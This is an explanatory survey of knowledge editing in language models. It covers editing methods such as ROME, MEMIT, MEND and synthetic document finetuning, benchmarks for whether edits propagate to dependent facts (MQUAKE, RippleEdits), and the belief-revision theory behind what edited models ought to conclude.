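# Knowledge editing and whether language models integrate the facts they learn

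## Editing a fact in a language model and what else must change

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, which number in the billions in most current models, so that its predictions fit a very large body of writing. The weights don't change after training, even when a new person takes office or someone finds an error. Retraining a large model to correct one name is far too expensive, so researchers look for smaller interventions. They also use these methods to deliberately insert false facts, partly because the training text is unlikely to have contained them, so a model that outputs one probably got it from the edit.

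Editing one fact in a language model should also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, if a model's training text ended while Boris Johnson was British prime minister and someone edits the model to name Rishi Sunak instead, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, Sunak's wife. If the model already connects Murty with Sunak, nobody should have to insert that answer separately. The example comes from *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions whose answers should change when a fact changes. Its real-world edits come from differences between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts. Edited models often name the new prime minister correctly but still get the spouse wrong.

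### Asking a model for a fact

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). To test whether a model holds the fact, they take a sentence template for the relation, fill in the subject and leave the object blank, as in "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is". They then compare the model's continuation with the object. The triple is the researchers' notation, and the model need not contain anything in that form. Researchers observe a tendency to complete certain sentences in certain ways, and the tendency depends on wording. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give this as one reason it is hard to catalogue what a model knows.

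The question about the prime minister's spouse is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires combining two or more facts. Rishi Sunak is the object of the first fact, (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak), and the subject of the second, (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty). A wrong answer counts against the edit only if the model could recall the marriage on its own. Zhong and colleagues therefore excluded every chain of facts containing an unedited fact that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, could not recall.

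An edit assigns a new object to a given subject and relation. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call this modification when it replaces a fact the model already holds, and injection when it adds a fact the model lacks. Injection can fill in a missing value, such as an unknown date of birth, or add to a list. In their example, adding a new sibling for the musician Prince should not remove his sister Tyka Nelson from the list of his siblings.

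Whether an edit modifies an existing fact or injects a new one depends on the model as well as the fact. For a model trained in 2021, the Sunak edit is a modification because it has to replace the model's existing answer, Boris Johnson. The training text also contained many sentences written on the assumption that Johnson was prime minister, including some about Carrie Johnson, and the edit does not directly change what the model learned from them.

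### Ways to insert a fact

Plain finetuning resumes training on a sentence that states the new fact. The model tends to overfit because it has only one sentence to learn from. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes models that fail to give the new answer when the question is rephrased and also change their answers to unrelated questions. Limiting how far the weights may move does not solve this problem.

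Mitchell and colleagues proposed MEND, a set of small auxiliary networks trained to convert the weight change that finetuning would make into a more selective one. Training on many sample edits rewards the networks when the model gives the new answer to a rephrased question and penalizes them for any change in its output on an unrelated input. It doesn't reward correct answers about facts that follow from the edit, such as who the prime minister's spouse is after an edit changes the prime minister. *PropMEND* (2025) later extended MEND with the aim of propagating edits to such facts.

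Locate-and-edit methods directly compute a change to chosen weight matrices. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject's name inside the network, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. The states that mattered most for recalling facts about the subject were in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name. Their editor, ROME, treats one such layer as a lookup table, with the subject as the key, and writes a new value under that key. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the change to directions that do not alter the layer's output for a large sample of existing facts.

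In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the edit lasts only as long as the prompt is in use. Some versions add worked examples chosen by a search component. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) varies the number of examples with the difficulty of the question.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) returns to finetuning but uses far more text. Another language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the fact were true, and the model being edited trains on them much as it originally trained on ordinary writing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000.

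These methods give the model different amounts of information, which matters when comparing them. ROME uses one sentence about Sunak. A set of synthetic documents about his premiership would very likely mention Murty at a state dinner, so a model trained on them might have learned the answer to the spouse question from the documents instead of inferring it.

### What the older tests measure

Mitchell and colleagues judged an editor by three properties, which they illustrated with a model trained in 2019 that might still name Theresa May as UK prime minister. After an edit that changes the answer to Boris Johnson, the model should give his name in reply to the original question (reliability) and to the rephrased question "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), and should answer as before when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for (locality). Later work mostly calls these properties efficacy, paraphrase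 (or generalization), and specificity.

Meng and colleagues made the specificity test harder in the ROME paper with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records of false facts. It checks facts about subjects closely related to the edited one, which an edit is more likely to damage than facts chosen at random. In the MEMIT paper's example, an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, and the tester then asks the model what sport Kobe Bryant plays.

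For the Sunak edit the tests come out roughly as follows, with the multi-hop question added for comparison.

| Test | Question after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is … | Rishi Sunak |
| Paraphrase | Who leads the British government? | Rishi Sunak |
| Specificity | Who is the prime minister of Canada? | The same as before the edit |
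| Propagation | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty |

In the efficacy, paraphrase and specificity tests, the passing answer is always either the new object or whatever the model said before the edit. A model could therefore get full marks by answering "Rishi Sunak" whenever it is prompted for the British prime minister and leaving its other answers unchanged, even if it still named Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. Only a question whose answer should change to something other than Sunak can reveal this failure, and these older tests include none.

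Editing a fact may not change how a model completes the same sentence in reverse. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits facts in only one direction, so changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits. Similarly, an edit that makes a model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with Sunak's name may not change how it completes "Rishi Sunak is the prime minister of".

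The scores can also overstate how well an editor performs, even on what they are meant to measure. CounterFact counts an edit as effective once the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the model would actually say something else. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested did worse when the model had to produce the whole answer unaided. The evaluations also lack negative examples, cases where the new object would be wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated sentences and fact-checking questions, and found that leading methods often succeeded through shortcuts.

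The meaning of "generality" has started to change. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it to include questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact, as well as paraphrases. A generality score under this definition therefore measures something different from one reported in 2021.

### Ripple effects and side effects

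Cohen and colleagues formally defined the missing requirement. Let K be the set of triples that represents a model's knowledge, and let δ be an edit that replaces one object with another. The ripple effect, R(δ), is the set of triples that the model has to add to K, change in K or delete from K to reflect the world after the edit. The severity of the edit is the number of triples in R(δ). Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because the Colosseum's country would also change, as would, presumably, the language Romans speak. Adding a sibling for Prince has a more local effect.

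In the Sunak case, R(δ) contains the addition of (Rishi Sunak, current office, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom) and the deletion of the matching triple for Johnson. It also contains a change to (United Kingdom, spouse of head of government, Carrie Johnson), whose object becomes Akshata Murty. The relation in that triple is a compound of "head of government" and "spouse". The marriages are not in R(δ), because Carrie Johnson is married to Boris Johnson whoever governs Britain. An edit that altered the triple for their marriage would introduce an error.

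R(δ) is a standard for what should happen after an edit, and propagation is the extent to which the edited model meets it. Nobody tests the whole set, which can be very large. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. The definition also doesn't provide a way to list the set's members, because a single new fact leaves much about the resulting world unsettled.

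Other researchers use "ripple effect" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) use it for the disturbance that an edit causes in a model's memory of other facts, which they say editing methods should aim to eliminate completely. They measure it by comparing the model before and after the edit on a database of existing facts. If one of those facts should have changed along with the edit, the measure would count the correct change as harm.

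Both senses remain in use. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) defines ripple effects as unintended changes, citing Cohen and colleagues for the term, and gives the example of an update to a political fact that alters the model's answer about music. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes positive from negative ripple effects and reports average rates above 60 per cent for both across five editors. It is simpler to reserve "ripple effect" for the changes an edit requires and to call the unwanted ones side effects. A ripple effect is missing if the edited model still names Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, while it is a side effect if the model now says Sunak leads Canada. An editor can reduce side effects by changing as little as possible, but this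 does not produce the missing ripple effects and may well prevent them.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

Suppose the edited model gives Sunak as prime minister but Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. The model may store each fact separately, so that changing one cannot change the others. Or it may connect the facts it learned in ordinary training, but the editing method put the new fact somewhere those connections don't reach. The wrong answer is consistent with both explanations, so it is unclear how much propagation failures show about how language models store facts and how much they show only about the editing methods.

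An edited model may be able to state the new fact but do little else with it. Slocum and colleagues ask whether editing produces "mere parroting" or something that resembles genuine belief, and the answer affects how to judge what a model does. Suppose a model edited to name Sunak as prime minister is working as an office assistant and addresses an invitation to the Prime Minister and Mrs Johnson. An agent's evidence is the information relative to which its credences (degrees of confidence) and choices count as reasonable or unreasonable. If Sunak's premiership is part of the model's evidence, the model has drawn a poor conclusion from that evidence. If it is not, the invitation may have been a reasonable choice on the evidence the model had, even though the model names Sunak when asked who the prime minister is.

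## Which beliefs a new fact should change

A propagation test needs a right answer to each of its questions. The answer is easy to find when the question is about the prime minister's spouse. It is harder to decide whether a model should still give the same occupation for a woman after an edit changes the university she attended. Philosophers and computer scientists were studying how a rational agent should revise its beliefs long before anyone edited a language model. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that knowledge editing shares the aims of that work and therefore faces the same unsolved problems.

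### Certain and probable consequences

Some consequences of an edit follow from the meaning of the relation, so accepting the edit while denying them is a contradiction. "Sibling" is symmetric, so if an edit gives Prince a new brother, Prince must also be a sibling of that brother. "Located in" is transitive, so if the Colosseum is in Rome, it is in whatever country Rome is in.

Other consequences come from combining the edit with a separate fact. For example, the answer "Akshata Murty" depends on Sunak's marriage. These consequences are just as certain, but only for a model that holds the other fact. Hase and colleagues assign probability 1 to the consequences in *MQUAKE* and in RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues built around six criteria.

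Many more consequences are only probable. A degree from a school of architecture makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone is an architect. In another of Hase and colleagues' examples, biologists discover a new species and an edit adds the fact that it is a vertebrate. It is hard to establish what probability the model should now assign to the animal being venomous, because most annotators don't know enough zoology to say, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are bad at putting accurate numbers on their uncertainty. Averaging the answers can also produce a figure that no annotator gave, such as 35 per cent when half answer 10 and half answer 60.

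### Giving up as little as possible

The dominant theory of belief revision is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The model represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything its members logically imply (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). No real agent has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it does.

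An agent can expand K by adding a sentence and removing nothing. It can contract K by removing a sentence, together with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence p and keeps the set consistent, and the standard definition builds it out of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first contracts its beliefs, K, by the negation of p, then adds p and whatever now follows. It always accepts p, and it keeps all of K if p conflicts with nothing in it. Otherwise, the agent should give up as few beliefs as possible.

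Suppose that before the edit that moves Rome to France, the agent believes that Rome is in Italy, that the Colosseum is in Rome and that the Colosseum is in Italy. It also knows that location is transitive and that no place is in both countries. The agent must give up the belief that Rome is in Italy, but its two beliefs about the Colosseum still jointly imply that Rome is not in France. It must therefore give up one of those too, and conclude either that the Colosseum is in France or that it is in Italy but not in Rome.

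To choose between these outcomes, AGM theorists rank beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which reflects how useful each belief is for explanation and inquiry, because neither consistency nor the number of beliefs lost settles the choice. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. A tester who scores "France" as the correct answer on a benchmark has to make the sensible assumption that the Colosseum's location in Rome is more entrenched than its location in Italy.

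Some theorists instead separate basic beliefs from derived ones. If the agent believed the Colosseum was in Italy only because Rome was, it gives up that belief when it gives up the belief about Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to.

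Abe and Bob would have given the same answers about the party and the vote beforehand. Two language models might likewise give the same answers to a tester's questions before an edit and reasonably give different ones afterwards. A model's training text probably states directly that the Colosseum is in Italy, so the model's position could be more like Abe's than the tester supposes.

The AGM postulates for revision also let an agent give up far more beliefs than "minimal change" suggests. When a new sentence conflicts with its earlier beliefs, the agent can satisfy the postulates by discarding all of them and keeping only the new sentence and its logical consequences. By that standard, the Sunak edit could erase everything else a model had learned and still count as a correct revision. Later theorists proposed extra conditions that limit the change to beliefs connected with the new information.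 Specificity tests impose a similar requirement on edited models.

### Degrees of belief

In the AGM model, a sentence is either in the belief set or not, so the theory cannot express how a different university changes the odds that someone is an architect. Bayesian epistemology instead uses credences, or degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities, which means they add up to 1 over a full set of mutually exclusive possibilities. The second, conditionalization, is that an agent who learns E and nothing else should reduce to zero its credence in every possibility that E rules out, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. A remaining possibility that the agent considered twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

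A well-known argument for these norms concerns an agent that bets according to its credences. Suppose it has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in the claim's negation. It will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is false. It spends $105 on the two bets and gets back $100 whether the claim is true or false.

The two norms govern how credences should change but put very little constraint on where they should start. An agent that has seen a hundred black ravens may become more or less confident that the next one will be black and still comply with both norms, depending on its prior (the credences it held before the evidence came in). Once someone has specified the prior and the strength of the evidence, though, the Bayesian standard determines a credence for every consequence, including the merely probable ones. This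 is one reason Hase and colleagues treat it as the gold standard. Much of their criticism is that an ordinary edit specifies so little about the prior or the strength of the evidence.

### What an edit leaves open

How much a new fact should change an agent's beliefs depends on what the agent already believes, so two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple seems to support the claim about ravens. The strength of that support depends on how many objects the agent thinks it has not yet seen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object is left, finding that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects are left, the apple is almost no evidence.

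An edited model could similarly give a surprising answer because it has an unusual background belief, even if the edit propagated correctly. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had accounted for this. The problem is serious for tests of probable consequences, because the expected answer reflects the tester's background beliefs. It does not affect tests of symmetric relations, and it mostly does not affect multi-hop questions if the tester has confirmed that the model holds the other facts involved.

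Some edits are compatible with several worlds. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing such worlds by their similarity to the actual one. A version of the AGM model makes the same comparison and moves the agent to the closest worlds in which the new sentence is true. If the all-American and all-Canadian worlds are equally close, the agent believes only what they have in common. It stops believing that Obama is American without coming to believe that he is Canadian.

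After an edit that gives Obama and Trudeau the same nationality, without specifying which, the question "What is Obama's nationality?" has no single correct answer. A benchmark can still test whether the model's answers for the two men match, because calling Obama American and Trudeau Canadian contradicts the edit whichever nationality they share. Edits that only deny something cause the same difficulty. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, many other addresses are consistent with the edit.

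Drastic edits are even harder. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Even if Rome moved to France, it's unclear whether Romans should now speak French, since that might depend on when the move happened. The many-worlds problem therefore weakens tests of remote consequences and of edits that don't name a definite replacement. It barely affects the Sunak edit, which names the new prime minister and doesn't change whom he is married to.

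Most edits also come without a source or context. The editor receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and a new completion, "London". A person who heard this claim would want to know who was making it, what they meant, and whether the Space Needle had moved to London or had always been there. Theorists call it updating when the world has changed, and revision when an agent learns something new about an unchanged world.

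The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book on the table should conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a person has just put a book there should not, because the magazine may have been there already. Likewise, if builders moved the Space Needle to London last year, old photographs of it in Seattle are genuine, but if it was always in London, those photographs need another explanation. A benchmark that includes questions about the building's past needs to specify whether the edit means that the building moved or that it was always in London. The spouse question doesn't require this distinction, because the right answer is Murty whether Sunak has just taken office or the model had the wrong prime minister from the start.

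The missing source also matters because whether a model should accept a new fact depends on who supplies it. The AGM rule that new information is always accepted works well when a trusted developer corrects a model, but much less well when a stranger types falsehoods into a chat window. Some later theories drop the rule and let the agent accept an input only if it is credible enough. Hase and colleagues note that editing tests don't specify when a model should defer and when it should resist, so a test that counts every refusal as a failure may penalize good judgement. But while doubt about the new fact would explain why a model still named Boris Johnson as prime minister and Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, it would not explain why a model named Sunak as prime minister and Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, unless the two answers imitated different authors in the training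 text, a possibility that Hase and colleagues also raise.

The last of these objections is that working out consequences takes computation, and an agent that traced every implication of every new fact would never do anything else. People usually think about a puzzling observation for a while and then move on, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. So it would be unreasonable to expect an edited model to contain all of R(δ), Cohen and colleagues' set of required changes. Comparisons between editors are also unfair if one uses much more computation than another. When Hase and colleagues wrote, they knew of no work that controlled for this.

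The effort of working out every consequence of a new fact doesn't excuse a failure on the spouse question, which takes one additional step. An agent also doesn't have to work everything out in advance. It could store the new fact and draw a conclusion when someone asks for it, which would fit Levi's reading of K as a set of commitments. A propagation test can allow for this by letting the model reason before it answers.

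### A test with known answers

Hase and colleagues responded by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and kept ten relations, arranged in five pairs in which one property affects the other. For instance, where someone studied affects their occupation, and where they were born affects their citizenship. A program then generated simple sentences about this world. Each fact had ten sentences, of which at least six named the most probable object and the rest could name a different one. The program also generated sentences that labelled claims as true or false or joined them with "and", "or" and "not". The full corpus contained 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and covered 100,000 facts.

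They trained a language model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus alone, going through it about five times. The model memorized more than 90 per cent of the facts.

They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus. It estimates basic facts, such as where Arthur Green studied, with a Categorical-Dirichlet model, which works by counting. Each possible school starts with a count of one and gains one for every sentence that places Green there. The probability that he attended a school is its count divided by the total for all schools. To find the probability that he is an architect, the model multiplies the probability that he attended each school by the share of architects among people from that school, then adds up the results.

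Suppose there are only four schools, and ten sentences say where Green studied. The numbers here are invented.

| School | Starting count | Sentences | Count before the edit | Count after the edit | P(architect given school) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,001 | 0.1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the edit the counts add up to 14, and the probability that Green is an architect is

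(10 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 14 = 9.6 / 14 ≈ 0.69.

The edit says that he studied at School C, and the Bayesian model treats it as a new observation with a weight of 1,000. The counts now add up to 1,014, and the probability becomes

(10 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 1,001 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 1,014 = 109.6 / 1,014 ≈ 0.11.

Learning Green's new school lowers the Bayesian model's probability that he is an architect from 0.69 to 0.11, even though the model received no new fact about his occupation. A language model that learned the new school but left the probability at 0.69 would be off by 0.58.

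The result depends heavily on the weight given to the edit. If the edit counted as a single extra sentence, the probability that Green is an architect would fall only to 0.65. Hase and colleagues built some test cases with a weight of 1,000 and others with the smallest weight that makes the edited fact at least 95 per cent probable. Their reported results use the smallest such weight, which in this example is 246 and lowers the probability to 0.13.

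They made the edits with LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition had rank 1, the simplest possible form, and they applied it to the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. They trained it for 40 steps on the new completion alone. They describe the method as extremely similar to ROME.

They prepared 5,000 test cases. About half of the edits repeated what the corpus said and half contradicted it. The table gives the results for all edits, and then for only the edits that changed the Bayesian model's answer to the downstream question, such as the person's occupation. Accuracy is agreement with the Bayesian model's most probable answer at that point. The errors are average differences between probabilities, so 0 is perfect.

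| Measure | All edits, before | All edits, after | Downstream answer should change, before | Downstream answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy, possible downstream fact | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Error against Bayesian model, edited fact | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Error against Bayesian model, possible downstream fact | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
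| Logical error, true/false | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Logical error, "not" | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Logical error, "and" | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Logical error, "or" | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Every edit succeeded on its own prompt, and accuracy on facts about other people and places barely changed. But where the downstream answer should have changed, the edited model was right only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, the edit moved Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University, which in this world made her most likely a politician, but the model didn't give that answer.

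Accuracy probably fell from 97 to 1 per cent because the right answer changed and the model's answer didn't, rather than because editing destroyed what the model knew about people's occupations. When an edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn in training, accuracy on the possible downstream fact fell only from 100 to 97 per cent. Presumably the model already had the occupation that went with the correct school, so its old answer was still right.

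The true/false measure compares the probability that the model completes a sentence with the new object and the probability that it calls the whole sentence true. Editing clearly made the mismatch between the two worse. The model could complete the sentence about Coates's university correctly without labelling the sentence true. The logical errors for "not", "and" and "or" were already large before any edit and hardly changed afterwards, so they mostly reflect the model's failure to learn what those words mean. The "and" and "or" measures also assume that the two claims are independent, which is only approximately true for a randomly chosen pair.

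Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their small model lacks some basic logical abilities and that edits to a larger one might work better. The result also depends on their Bayesian model, which predicts a person's occupation entirely from their school, without separately using the corpus's statements about that person's own job. This makes sense in the artificial world, where the program chose the occupation in each sentence using the probabilities for the person's school. In real life, ten reports that Coates was a Hollywood producer would be a good reason to keep believing it after learning that she had attended a different university. The 1 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that these edits did not carry over to the dependencies in the corpus, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary language model should change someone's occupation whenever an edit changes their education.

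### Updating on evidence in the prompt

Researchers have since compared much larger models with the Bayesian standard, mostly by putting the evidence in the prompt. In the earlier studies, the models did poorly. A Bayesian agent's current prediction should equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, so it shouldn't expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in 2024, in experiments on simple synthetic data. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and lost confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference.

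Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models update their beliefs consistently with their own probabilities. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to that remark if the speaker were a fan of each author, used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far the odds should shift, and compared this with the actual shift. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts rose with model size, reaching 0.74 for a model with nearly 15 billion weights. But all the models shifted too little, and even that one shifted only about half as far as its own probabilities implied. Imran and colleagues don't know why, and they tested only models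 with no training beyond text prediction.

Testing self-consistency partly avoids the problem of background beliefs, because the prior comes from the model and not the tester. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying models' tendency to agree with their users, tests self-consistency using probabilities that the model states in words, but these can differ from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence in an answer by assigning it a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure of it", and that editing one may leave the other unchanged.

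More recent models do much better when they can reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on a game of twenty questions and on ProteinWorld, an invented science in which a model identifies a protein from a series of experiments. Every protein class, attribute and experiment is fictional, so the model can't rely on memory, and the experimenters can calculate the correct probabilities. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern models that reasoned first calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close even on problems that have no exact solution.

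These results make it unlikely that current models fail to propagate edits just because they can't do the inference, but they don't show that an edited model will do it. In ProteinWorld, the prior and the evidence are both in the prompt. After a weight edit, the model has to recall the new fact from its weights, recognize that it bears on the question, and recall the other facts it needs. Hase and colleagues doubt that a few steps of finetuning would draw on any ability to revise beliefs, since a model trained to predict a fixed body of text has had little reason to learn one.

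## What the benchmarks found

RippleEdits and MQUAKE, both from 2023, supplied much of the early evidence that edits to language models do not propagate. RippleEdits uses many short questions about the facts around an edit, while MQUAKE uses longer questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts that includes the edit. The largest model whose weights were edited in either benchmark was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and no model tested was newer than 2023. The scores therefore reflect early editing methods on small models, although later benchmarks have found some of the same problems in newer models.

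### Six tests around one edit

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the six criteria in RippleEdits with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession |
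| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before the edit |

The two compositionality tests differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. It comes first in the question about professions and second in the question about Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded. The question about the British prime minister's spouse belongs under compositionality I. Only logical generalization and the two compositionality tests measure ripple effects. Subject aliasing is closer to a paraphrase test, while preservation and relation specificity check for side effects.

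Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand to work out which answers an edit should change, and one rule gives siblings the same mother. If Carminowe already has a different mother from Prince, an edit that makes them siblings must also change either his mother or Prince's, unless they are half-siblings. The edit doesn't specify which, so a tester who expects Prince's mother to stay the same is again assuming that one belief is more entrenched than another.

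The benchmark covers 54 relations and has three groups of edits. The first contains 2,000 facts added to or changed in Wikidata after July 2022. The other two contain 1,000 false facts each, one about randomly chosen subjects and one about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. A program made the false facts by replacing the true object with another of the same type, for example replacing Paris with London as the capital of France. The three groups total 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. The average number of test questions per edit ranges from roughly 19 to 27, depending on the group.

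Cohen and colleagues applied two filters before scoring the models. They kept an edit only if the edited model gave the new object when asked for it directly, and they kept a test question only if the unedited model could supply the other facts needed to answer it. So if an edited model gives the wrong profession for Prince's new sibling, Carminowe, the cause can't be that the edit failed or that the model lacked Carminowe's profession to begin with. The drawback is that different models were scored on different questions. For GPT-J, 34 per cent of the questions about random subjects passed the filters, compared with 76 per cent of the questions about popular ones.

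### Low averages, and lower scores inside them

Cohen and colleagues edited four models with ROME, MEMIT or MEND and found average scores between 38 and 66 per cent. These averages overstate propagation because they cover all six criteria. For example, MEMIT averaged 49.6 per cent for edits about popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. It scored 100 per cent on both subject aliasing and preservation, but averaged only about 24 per cent across logical generalization (6.7), compositionality I (45.2) and compositionality II (21.2).

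No editing method was best on every test. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored 39.1 per cent on logical generalization, compared with 26.5 for ROME and 29.0 for MEMIT, but it scored less than half as high as they did on the two compositionality tests. ROME's average score rose with model size, from a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights up to GPT-NeoX.

The popularity of the subject made a large difference. ROME's score on logical generalization in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular subjects require more changes. Wikidata holds about 115 facts on the average popular subject in the benchmark and 13 on the average random one. This fits the idea that a model has more to revise when its training data contained more about the subject. But the filters removed many more questions about random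 subjects, and those that remained may have been easier.

In-context editing did considerably better. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact at the start of the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and then asked the test question. On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA, which has seven billion weights. With the fact in its prompt, LLaMA also came close to GPT-3, which is 25 times larger.

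Even with the fact in the prompt, GPT-3 scored only 31.0 per cent on logical generalization for popular subjects, while LLaMA scored 57.2. Cohen and colleagues read 100 answers from each model and found that GPT-3 had declined to answer in 49 cases and LLaMA in 28. At least part of GPT-3's low score therefore came from caution rather than bad inference. Caution may be sensible when a question assumes something false about a famous person, since the question may not have a single right answer.

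### What the wrong answers were

Cohen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to 200 questions for each combination of three models and two editing methods. Fewer than half of these answers repeated what the model had said before the edit, as when it still names Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife.

| Model | Method | Old answer | No answer | Other wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
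| GPT-2 | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | In-context editing | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context editing | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | In-context editing | 11% | 71% | 18% |

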